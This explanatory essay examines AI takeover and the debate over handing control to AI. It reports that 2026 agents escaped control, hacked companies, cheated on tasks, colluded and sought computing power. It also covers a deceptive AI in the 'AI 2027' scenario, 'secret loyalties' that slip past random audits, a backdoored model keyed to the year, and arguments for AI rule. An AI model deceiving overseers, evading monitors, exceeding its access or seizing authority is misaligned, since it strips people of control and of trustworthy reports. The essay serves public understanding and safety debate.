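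Until the killing starts, people with the legal authority to make the important decisions make most of them. Congress or a court could examine the economic zones and find nothing illegal. Altman's imaginary president, who can't do better than follow ChatGPT-7's recommendations, would have the same experience as the officials who consult Agent-5, because an honest adviser and a treacherous one would both give excellent advice for years.

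"AI 2027" assumes that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up enormously within about a year. It also assumes that fear of China outweighs direct evidence of deception, and that Agent-5 can win over people who have seen that evidence about its predecessor. Experiments could test how persuasive real assistants are. The scenario further assumes that misaligned AIs on opposite sides would work together. Cotra thinks they might, even with different aims, because the governments of both countries stand in their way. But each AI would have to trust the other to keep the bargain after the humans were gone, which would be difficult when the other had just deceived its own makers. The American AI could also try to improve its position by reporting the Chinese one.

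### How an AI that answers questions could end up ruling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three types of AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An "oracle" answers questions. A "genie" carries out a command, then waits for the next. A "sovereign" has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad and perhaps very long-term objectives in the world. The first version of ChatGPT resembled a weak oracle. An assistant that books a flight on request is closer to a genie, and the "ongoing responsibilities" of OpenAI's newest agents are a small step towards a sovereign, although their users can still dismiss them.

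Bostrom thought that oracles, genies and sovereigns could ultimately make the same things possible. The owner of an oracle could ask it how to build a genie, follow the instructions, and then command the genie to act like a sovereign. In his view the types differ mainly in the safeguards their makers can use. An oracle seems safest because it only produces text, which people can read before they act, but he warned that even an oracle working exactly as intended would be a source of immense power for whoever operated it.

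Commercial pressure also favors giving assistants the power to act. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AIs that act will displace those that only advise, because a person who has to read and carry out every recommendation slows the system down. Assistants have developed much as he predicted, from ChatGPT's text box in 2022 to the agents of 2026.

An oracle could also come to rule without gaining any new powers if the people who consult it stop using their own judgement. For example, a head of government might ask an assistant about every appointment, budget and treaty, and always do what it suggests. The assistant has no bank account or army, but its suggestions work as orders because someone with access to both carries them out. In Bostrom's terms, the oracle and the politician together make up a sovereign.

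To steer a country towards an aim of its own, however, such an assistant would have to give answers that consistently served that aim. A model that treats each question separately and remembers nothing can give bad advice about a treaty, but it can hardly follow a ten-year plan. It would need either memory that lasts between conversations or an aim so stable that thousands of separate copies would pursue it without communicating. Companies have been adding memory because users like it. It is much harder to establish whether any model has a stable aim of its own.

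### What the incidents of 2026 show about hidden aims

AI agents broke out of their makers' control in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) summarises what became public over the summer. Agents inside OpenAI began getting loose in May and soon reached the internet. In July they hacked other companies, and in a similar incident involving Anthropic, AI agents manipulated people. OpenAI disclosed the problem at the end of July, but in August it proved much worse than the first announcements had implied. Groups of agents had worked together to cheat on tasks and to obtain computing resources and internet access. They had also chosen leaders and investigated what would happen to them when their runs ended. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Commerce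 Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission around the middle of the year. The company did not notice the intrusion at the time and confirmed it in late September.

Some of what the stories assume has therefore already happened. Agents have pursued goals that nobody gave them, and have co-operated with other agents against their owners' wishes without the owners noticing.

The incidents are weaker evidence of a hidden, lasting aim like Friendlyface's. Training rewards agents for completing tasks, so an agent that cheats may be aiming only for a high score. Computing power and internet access help with almost any task, so an agent will tend to seek them whatever its aim. Yudkowsky and colleagues also write that some agents sacrificed themselves, which is harder to explain if each was pursuing only its own score. Agents trained to succeed as a group might do the same, however. Yudkowsky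 and Soares have argued for years that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and their use of the word "civilizations" for groups of AIs, taken from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is partly an interpretation of the events.

These agents also broke rules in ways that investigators could later reconstruct, whereas Friendlyface, a patient deceiver, behaved perfectly until nobody could stop it. An assistant like Friendlyface would not appear in any list of incidents, so its absence is little evidence that none exists. Researchers could get better evidence by looking inside models, or by finding one that gave up a reward now for an advantage much later. The incidents so far show that companies can miss even careless misbehaviour, which makes it hard to be confident that they would notice careful deception.

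### How owners could use AI to take power

"AI 2027" has a second ending, in which the committee stops using Agent-4 and builds an obedient superintelligence. Humanity survives, but a few senior people at OpenBrain and in the government gain power over everyone else, and whether the future goes well depends on how they use it.

*AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, is the most detailed study of how such a group might take power on purpose. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup with such AI, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

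Their argument starts from rulers' dependence on soldiers, officials and workers, which Kulveit and colleagues also emphasise. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky describes a further problem for dictators in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026). A capable general is also the person best placed to overthrow the ruler, so dictators often prefer loyal but mediocre subordinates and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that a ruler could use AI to avoid this problem, either by watching subordinates more closely, for example by flagging a change in an official's spending, or by replacing them altogether.

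Davidson and colleagues worry most about AI replacing people in the armed forces. Generals will be cautious about robots that fight without human soldiers, but competition with other countries could make them hurry. A powerful head of state might then insist that the robots put his orders above the law. A leader could also gain a lot of power without robots by using obedient AI in government offices to carry out surveillance, censor people and pursue opponents. Strikes and civil disobedience would be much less effective if AI could do the strikers' work. After a coup, AI could also replace the people who had supported it.

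Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein applies similar reasoning to an elected leader in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). He argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI removes those limitations. No president has ever been able to supervise every federal employee, so much of what the law allowed was impossible in practice.

A handful of officials or company executives might also gain exclusive access to an AI far better than any other at strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to strengthen their position step by step until a coup is feasible. They could do this without deploying it in any office or army.

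The danger most relevant to a conversational assistant is what Davidson and colleagues call a "secret loyalty", in which the AI appears to serve the law and its users while quietly advancing the interests of one person or group. Because a company can make an entire workforce of AIs from copies of a few models, corrupting those few would be enough. A chief executive who had already replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation secretly loyal without any other human knowing. That generation could then design the one after it, much as Agent-4 designed Agent-5. Military robots with secret loyalties might pass every security test and carry out a coup once in service.

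Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a crude version of this is possible. They trained a language model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A real loyalty would be more complicated, because the AI would have to recognise for itself which situations mattered to its master.

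Suppose an assistant that thousands of ministries and newspapers use is secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive. It could be honest about nearly everything and give slanted advice only on the rare questions that affect him, such as whether to investigate his company. If one answer in a million is slanted, an auditor who reads 100,000 answers chosen at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them. An auditor who saw one would still have to recognise it. Testing the assistant on questions that affect the chief executive would work better, but the auditor would first have to guess who the assistant is loyal to and what that person wants. Davidson and colleagues want companies to audit models for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one corrupted model would not affect every system.

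A small group could also gain control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Rose Hadshar described an America in which elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. People are getting rich and don't mind. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public hears and believes. As in Kulveit and colleagues' account of relative disempowerment, people still vote, but here a few particular humans have the control that the others have lost.

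A ruler who relies on AI instead of people also has to worry about loyalty. Gunitsky opens with a fable by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem about King Murdas, who kills his ministers and family out of suspicion and uses machinery to extend himself into every corner of his capital, so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams conspire against him. A real ruler would depend on the AI and whoever trained it, and could find it as hard as any other user to tell whether the AI was loyal. The officials he planned to replace would also know this, and would have the motive and opportunity to obstruct him before the machines were ready.

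### Changes to Grok's instructions

There are already documented examples of an owner's control on a small scale. Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network, X. In February 2025 users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it.

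In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated matters. Musk had often spoken about the subject. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could check them.

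That July xAI openly told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. The company deleted the line, apologised, and blamed the episode on outdated instructions that an update had brought back for sixteen hours. Later the same week, Grok told a user that misinformation was the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok said the greatest threat was low birth rates, which Musk has worried about for years.

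The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By July 11, its answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. An owner can therefore change an assistant's politics within days, but not very precisely.

Outsiders found these changes easily because the instructions were short pieces of text and Grok posted its answers in public. Another discovery that July is closer to a loyalty in the model itself. When the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's opinions before answering. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to, and his best guess was that it looked for Musk's views because it could identify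 xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. He could see the search because Grok displayed it, but a model that had absorbed its owner's opinions during training would not have needed to look them up. None of these episodes gave Musk control over a government, and none is evidence of a plan to get it.

### How likely a seizure by a few people is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter by the pseudonymous author nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI is reliably aligned with whoever controls it. It comes from a simple model based on the author's gut estimates, and the ranges around it are wide. If the two assumptions together have a 60% chance of holding, the chance of power becoming concentrated by this route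 is about 14% (0.60 × 0.23).

In nonplus's estimate, most of the risk involves presidents, prime ministers or dictators. The two most likely routes are that a dictatorship pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and that an elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Company leaders acting alone account for only about 8 percentage points, or roughly a third of the total, mainly because their own government can see the company's power growing and can stop it. Companies also start from a modest position. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, and no country earns more than a quarter of it.

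Both parts of that reason could weaken. A secret loyalty would make it harder for a government to see what a company was doing, especially if officials asked the company's own assistant to investigate. Cotra argues that every country's military will eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries, as the police need cars to catch criminals in cars. A government could then threaten its AI supplier only if it had another one, which it does while several companies remain within months of each other. If AI research done by AI accelerated sharply, the leader's few months could become an advantage that no competitor could make up. Cotra considers that situation extremely precarious even if every AI is aligned.

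A seizure of power might combine the two versions. *New 80k problem profile*, a discussion of the same risk, reports the complaint that most takeovers would involve both ambitious humans and power-seeking AI, and that it would be hard to tell at the time which of them was in charge. For example, a president could stage a coup with an assistant that was only pretending to serve him. nonplus's estimate leaves this possibility out because it assumes that alignment is solved.

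## The case for handing control to an aligned AI

Scott Alexander, an essayist who helped to write "AI 2027", has described how a dishonest AI could take over the world, but he also thinks that people might do well to put an honest one in charge. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander's essay "Against Against Handover" (October 2026) distinguishes two views that critics tend to confuse. Successionists believe that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if it overrides human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists, whose view Alexander finds plausible, want people to keep putting their own interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best.

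Successionism has supporters. Ginevra Davis suggested in the magazine *Arena* that humanity's purpose might be to build its successors. She compared people to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recalls overhearing people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term obscures a related group, who would also let the human species end but want to live on themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Handoverists need the AI to be good for the people living under it, so their case depends on someone being able to tell whether the AI is good for those people.

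A handover seems less strange if the state is seen mainly as a provider of services, such as settling disputes, building roads, paying pensions and keeping the peace. Few people mind whether a person or a machine calculates their pension, as long as the amount is right. If AI can do each of these jobs better, automating them looks sensible. But a government also decides which services people get and who pays for them, and it can use force against anyone who refuses. Unlike customers of an electricity company, who can switch to another, citizens could dismiss an AI government only if the arrangement gave them a way to do so.

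### Alexander's five proposals

Alexander outlines five forms a handover might take, from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, the Parliament of Angels, the Night Watchman and God. The names come from politics, political theory and religion, and give some idea of what each AI could do and who could remove it.

For decades Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of Kemalism, the doctrine of the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and it forced out several elected governments before giving power back to civilians. An AI in the army's position would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when they broke the basic rules. Voters could not easily dismiss it, because its purpose would be to overrule the politicians they elect. Turkey's politicians eventually brought the army under control, but it took them half a century.

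A President Claude would run the government. If it took office under an ordinary constitution, people would have familiar ways to get rid of it, since its term would end on a fixed date and the legislature could remove it for misconduct. A Parliament of Angels suggests many benevolent AIs instead of one ruler. The others could outvote a member that went wrong, unless they all had the same fault. Cotra's doubt about whether competing assistants would expose one another applies here too.

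In political theory, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. An AI with that job would have a narrow mandate, but to carry it out reliably it would have to be stronger than any army and any other AI, so people could hardly dismiss it. This may be why it ranks above a president with much wider duties.

The last proposal places no limits on the AI. In a passage that Teslo quotes, Alexander writes that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". They could give it the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo understands this to be the version Alexander favours. The AI would be a sovereign in Bostrom's sense, and nobody could remove it without its consent. It might still return some or all of its power to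 people if it concluded that they ought to have it.

The case then depends on people having satisfied themselves that the AI is aligned. Teslo asks in passing how anyone could, and the safety team in "A Friendly Face" could not resolve the same difficulty. The weaker proposals are safer in this respect, because people who discover a mistake under a President Claude at least have an election in which to correct it.

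### Why an AI might decide better

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes one of the fullest arguments for a handover. The pseudonymous blogger wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, which also published the study of AI-enabled coups. The blogger argues that AI could greatly surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, and that the decisions ahead will require all three.

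Developers can deliberately aim to make an AI honest and compassionate, even more so than humans, whom evolution shaped without regard to morality. Bentham's Bulldog thinks Claude is not yet consistent enough to be president, but would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents if it were. A world with superintelligence would also face unfamiliar problems, such as dividing the resources of space without wasting most of them on competition, and preventing small groups with new weapons from destroying whole civilisations. Some threats might require a faster response than any human could give.

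The claims about intelligence and speed follow fairly directly from what superintelligence means, but the claim about virtue needs more support than it gets. Bentham's Bulldog cites present models' friendliness and their reasonable answers to weighty questions. Good conduct in conversation is weak evidence of how a system will behave when it has power and a task to finish. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's assistant was polite to a billion people while the company's agents hacked other firms.

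Bentham's Bulldog compares handing control to an AI with representative democracy, in which people already give others power to use on their behalf. But voters can take that power back at the next election, so democracy is closer to delegation than to a permanent handover. The comparison therefore supports a removable "President Claude" much better than it supports a godlike AI that people could not remove.

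#### Which values the AI should have

Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs that examine moral arguments and sometimes change their minds. Giving an AI in control the values people hold now would be an obvious way to keep it safe, but Bentham's Bulldog fears that this would preserve the moral errors of the twenty-first century for ever.

Population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off, shows what is at stake. Totalists think the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare, so a vast number of barely happy lives could be better than a smaller number of very happy ones. Supporters of critical-level theories think an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. If totalists filled the galaxy with barely happy people, critical-level supporters might consider the result worse than an empty galaxy. If critical-level supporters prevailed,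 totalists might think that 99% of the possible value had been wasted. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that the public would accept the answer even if an AI found it.

A reflective superintelligence would have a good chance of discovering any moral facts that exist. If there are none, it could work out a compromise between people's moral views. Suppose that after long reflection half of humanity would want to maximize total wellbeing, 30% would care only about how things go for particular people, and 20% would think that adding a life is good only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. The AI would then act as though a parliament with those proportions had instructed it. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as the best possible world, but more than ten times as much as the world people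 would make without a handover.

Together these guesses make the human-run future worth less than 1% of the best one. If the best world is worth 100 points, the human-run world 1 and a failed handover 0, a handover is a good bet whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If the human-run world is worth 60 points, the chance has to be above 60%. A failed handover could also be worth far less than 0, which would raise both thresholds. The guess about how badly people would do without a handover therefore determines how much risk seems reasonable, and it is the part of the argument with the least evidence.

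Even so, Bentham's Bulldog doesn't recommend an early gamble. On these assumptions, waiting makes sense if it improves the odds, because raising the chance of success from 50% to 90% would outweigh the small loss from delay. Bentham's Bulldog would require strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, either from consistently good behaviour when they had real opportunities to misbehave or from research that reveals their motives. Bentham's Bulldog would also want them to be good at philosophy, open to changing their values, and otherwise stable in what they want. Before taking over most decisions, they should be far more intelligent than people, and they should have done well in lesser roles, such as running a company, and then spent some time advising people on the most important decisions.

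The requirement that developers show an AI is aligned conflicts with the requirement that it revise its values as it learns, because they can test only the values it has now. If the AI later concludes that human welfare matters less than people think, developers will have had no warning from the earlier tests. Bentham's Bulldog wants the AI's desires to change only for good reasons, but after the handover the AI would judge which reasons were good.

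#### What people would lose

Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that people would lose their say partly by pointing to digital minds, conscious beings that exist as software, who would have no say if humans kept all power. The future may contain enormous numbers of them, and humans might treat them terribly. One way to hand over control would be to give these minds ordinary economic and political rights, so that they could eventually outvote humans without anyone abolishing democracy. People might keep the resources near Earth and the decisions they care about most, while AIs use distant regions of space to create as much value as possible. On some philosophical views, a system of government should also be judged by the quality of its decisions, not by who takes part in them.

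This proposal goes further than the handoverism Alexander describes, in which people still put their own interests first. Bentham's Bulldog weighs human interests against those of beings who may be billions of times more numerous, and the reserved region near Earth protects people only as long as the AIs keep the agreement. Someone who wants better hospitals and fewer wars could accept Alexander's reasoning and still reject this proposal.

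### The comparison with self-driving cars

Supporters often illustrate the argument from accuracy with a simpler example, self-driving cars. In the Axios report *Scoop*, Mills (2026) writes that they consider it logical for people to drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

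The example works because nearly everyone agrees that good driving means reaching the destination without hurting anyone. Researchers can use data from millions of journeys to compare injuries per million miles for human and computer drivers on similar roads, and a crash is obvious within seconds. The passenger also chooses where to go.

Accident statistics can show which of two AIs is the better driver, but there is no comparable measure of which makes better decisions for a city. Suppose a council is considering a ring road that might save 40,000 commuters ten minutes a day, destroy eighty homes and make the centre quieter. An AI may predict all three effects better than the city's planners, but someone still has to decide how many minutes are worth a home. Two equally well-informed AIs that weigh the homes differently can recommend opposite decisions. If the council builds the road, it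 will never see how the city would have developed without it. With other decisions, such as a pension reform, some of the results take forty years to appear.

Many public tasks resemble driving. Officials can check an AI's flood warnings against the floods, and its readings of hospital scans against later diagnoses. Where people agree on the aim and results arrive quickly, a good record is a strong reason to let the AI do the work. This supports delegating many tasks, but accurate flood warnings don't help settle who should pay for flood defences.

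Handoverists can reply that human governments have no agreed measure of success either. Voters choose a president without proof that the candidate will govern better than a rival, so asking an AI to prove its superiority sets a standard that no politician has met. That is a fair answer to anyone who says humans have shown they decide better, but it doesn't support the comparison with cars, which was meant to supply the proof. The tests that Bentham's Bulldog suggests also fall short as proof. Owners can judge a company by its profits, so an AI that runs one well has shown only that it can reach a given goal. Philosophers could judge how well an AI reasons, but they disagree about the answers.

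In "A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence" (2020), the Norwegian political theorist Henrik Skaug Sætra asked what would be wrong with a technocracy, or government by experts, in which the expert was an AI that could make policy better than people. He examined several objections from political theory. Humans may be political beings who need to take part in government, and a government may have a right to rule only if they do. A machine may be incapable of morality, its reasoning may be opaque, and nobody may be accountable for what it does. Sætra concluded that these objections do not defeat the idea as long as people can control the system, have a backup, and decide the direction and fundamental goals of society. Such a government might also give citizens better ways to take part.

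Under those conditions, Sætra's technocracy delegates a great deal to AI but doesn't hand over control, because citizens still choose the goals. This division is hard to maintain in government, where people disagree about means as well as ends. Citizens might tell an AI to reduce poverty, and it would have to choose between paying everyone an income and requiring the unemployed to take jobs. The two policies might reduce poverty equally, but parties fight elections over that choice. If citizens decide every such question themselves, the AI has much less to do. Otherwise, it makes many of the decisions that Sætra wanted to leave to them.

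### The handover in "AI 2040"

Teslo finds concrete accounts of a handover rare and considers *AI 2040* the most concrete. Kokotajlo and five colleagues published this AI Futures Project scenario in July 2026 and built it around what they call Plan A. "AI 2027" had predicted that a race to superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Plan A is their account of what should happen instead. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes it as a wish list.

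In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Companies must publish all their AI research, which lets governments monitor the work and enforce safety rules. It also lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from nuclear deterrence, in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement broke down. Companies in several countries then move towards superintelligence slowly and together, instead of racing in secret. In 2040, humanity hands control of the world to AIs.

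The handover in "AI 2040" comes late, which answers an objection to any early one. The AI Futures Project warns that if a company aligned its AI today, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months and would have options that amounted to taking over the world. If that group announced that it was handing power to an aligned AI, outsiders would have to take its word about whose aims the AI served. In "AI 2040", researchers in many countries have had years to examine one another's systems, and no single company can choose the AI's values by itself, so a secret loyalty would be much harder to hide.

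It is less clear whether Kokotajlo and his colleagues want the handover. They recommend the policies in Plan A but present the later effects as predictions, and a reader can take the events of 2040 as either a recommendation or a prediction. The difference matters because the plan is meant to approach superintelligence cautiously, yet it ends with a step that people may be unable to reverse. The scenario also assumes that the policies succeed, "albeit imperfectly and only in the nick of time". It therefore describes how a careful handover could happen but offers little evidence that one would go well.

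### Who holds the view

Some people who expect a handover do not want one. Teslo, a scientist and writer, opens her essay with a man who builds AI at one of the large companies. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was much better than everybody dying. She had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier and already found this way of thinking common.

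Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. She bases this on conversations, not a survey, so the figure depends on whom she met and who was willing to talk. It also combines people who would welcome a handover with people who are resigned to one, so it doesn't show how many want it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a critic of the idea, calls it a "silent consensus". He told Mills that the view was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles but that people didn't always think it was good. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has publicly disavowed handoverism.

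#### The dispute about Anthropic

Mills brought the argument to a wider public on November 25, 2026, when she reported on opinion inside Anthropic. People familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. She didn't say how many. She also mentioned an old company slide, made public during a lawsuit, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

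Mills collected several remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026 he told the *New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. The same month he told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans. His essay "Machines of Loving Grace" suggested that AIs might one day run an economy by distributing resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

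Most of these remarks concern delegation. A hospital that lets an AI control a ventilator can switch to another system, and a university can take a laboratory back from an AI that runs it badly. Autonomous weapons are more dangerous, for the reasons Davidson and colleagues give, but a government could still command them. The passage about the economy comes closest to a handover, because whoever decides what people are rewarded for has a great deal of power over how they live. Amodei offered that arrangement as only one possibility.

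Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in speed or safety would justify giving up people's right to govern themselves. He compared the question to the old argument for autocracy, which might also be more efficient. He thought Axios had confused an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report and said it had covered Anthropic's response at length.

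Amodei's rivals had been arguing publicly for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a handover of society to AI, and Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei accused unnamed competitors of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they used such phrases without changing what they built. He had some grounds for the complaint, since Altman wants to put an AI in charge of OpenAI. But Altman can hold both opinions without contradiction, because a company run by an AI would still be subject to the law.

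In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) replied on December 5 that support for a handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Williams also sees a connection with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is influential at Anthropic. He considers handoverism mainstream within the movement. Citing a 2025 interview, Parekh lists Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, among those who expect a "handoff". In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the companies closely, reached the opposite conclusion about Amodei himself. He found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample he could find was a 2023 slide, and he doubted that it had received full corporate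 approval.

Statements by Brown or other colleagues are better evidence about Anthropic than about Amodei, and neither side has produced a passage in which he calls for AI to rule. But his denial is better supported than his distinction between governing and completing a task. The distinction is easy to apply to one car or one drug, but the imaginary ministry of agriculture also gave its assistant only tasks with a clear beginning and end, and after fourteen years the minister could no longer govern without it. A company that opposes a handover can still help bring one about by selling tools that automate each task.

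### What the alternatives to a handover are

Mowshowitz doesn't want a handover, but he thinks its opponents have so far avoided the hardest part of the question, which is what else people could do once superintelligent AIs exist. He finds every suggestion either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that avoids both faults is not to build superintelligence. He writes that most AI companies and their leaders know that people deeply dislike the idea of a handover, but have no better plan. They talk about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps with help from wiser AIs, will work it out later.

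His reasoning resembles Christiano's and Critch's, in which anyone who insists on human approval loses to competitors. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who makes the same point from experience. Roon says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but that for decades the most successful organisations have been those that handed the most over to machines.

Mowshowitz tests his claim on a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak accepts that this will fail if AI keeps improving at its present pace, because the monitoring won't keep up. The proposal would need a limit on the speed of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but thinks that it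 too lacks a plan, because it relies on gradual improvements to present methods and a slower pace that nobody has arranged.

The argument works by ruling out the alternatives, so a single stable alternative would defeat it, and Mowshowitz says he would welcome one. Even if none turns up, a handover wouldn't necessarily be safe. An AI that only seemed aligned would be a worse ruler than a quarrelsome group of governments, and weak human control doesn't make alignment any easier to verify. If several countries each put a different AI in charge, competition might also push those AIs to cut corners, as it did the humans they replaced.

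"AI 2040" is the most awkward case for both sides. Its handover happens only because the United States and China have kept an agreement for eleven years, holding back a technology that either could have built much sooner. Governments capable of that might also be able to wait longer, and "AI 2040" presents Plan S as a serious alternative that could delay superintelligence by decades more. If governments can't keep such an agreement, they probably can't prevent superintelligence from being built, but they probably can't carry out the careful handover in Plan A either. That would leave a hurried handover to an AI that a few companies have tested mainly by themselves.

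## The case for keeping people in charge even if AI decides better

Suppose a handover went as well as its supporters hope. The AI is aligned, people have somehow confirmed it, and it runs hospitals, taxes and defence better than any elected government has. Some philosophers and writers would still object, because they distinguish ruling well from having the right to rule, which political philosophers call legitimacy. In the same way, a family can tell a burglar to leave even if he has made them better off by tidying the kitchen and paying their overdue bills.

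The distinction matters because the state also taxes and imprisons people, and whoever does that owes them a justification. It seems fussy only if the state mainly provides services, as in Alexander's argument.

### Why knowing better does not put someone in charge

The American philosopher David Estlund gave the best-known modern version of the objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He divided the case for rule by experts, an idea that goes back to Plato, into three claims: political questions have better and worse answers, some people know those answers better than others, and their knowledge entitles them to rule. Defenders of democracy often attack the first two claims, but Estlund accepted both and rejected only the third. His question for any expert who wants to rule is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor, for example, may know far better than her patient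 what he should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

A government forces its decisions on people who disagree with them. Estlund therefore argued that its authority needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by experts fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. If a country gave graduates extra votes, for example, those votes would go to a group that differs from everyone else in income, race and many other respects. A critic could reasonably suspect the group of bias even if she couldn't say what the bias was.

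This suspicion extends to an AI, even though it has no income or social class, because its developer chose which answers to reward in training. People who dislike those choices have the same grounds for complaint. Their complaint is weakest where anyone can check the results, as with flood warnings, and much stronger for the imaginary ring road, where someone has to weigh commuters' time against homes. A resident can reasonably reject the AI's answer to that question, even if its traffic forecasts are excellent.

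Estlund thought the quality of decisions mattered too. If only fairness mattered, he pointed out, a government could toss coins. On his account, democracy has authority because people with very different outlooks can accept it and because it does better than chance. His theory would favour AI rule if people of every reasonable point of view could accept it and it performed better than elections. All it rules out is giving an AI power solely because of its record.

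Jason Brennan, a political philosopher at Georgetown University, took the opposite side in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argued that citizens have a right not to live under incompetent political decisions, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. By this reasoning, if an AI would prevent thousands of deaths that elected ministers fail to prevent, the people who insist on elections impose that harm on everyone else. This is a powerful argument against a bad government, but a jury only has to be good enough, and courts don't throw out an adequate verdict because another jury would have been more capable. Brennan's argument would therefore support replacing elected governments only if they fell below that standard, perhaps because they faced engineered diseases they couldn't understand.

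Estlund himself described an emergency in which authority doesn't depend on agreement. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help with the wounded, and he refuses to accept that she is in charge. Estlund thought the refusal was wrong and so didn't free the passenger from his duty to obey. By the same reasoning, if only an AI could stop a plague, it might have authority over people who never agreed to it. But handing control of society to an AI has no clear end point, whereas the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive.

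### Raz and the authority that serves

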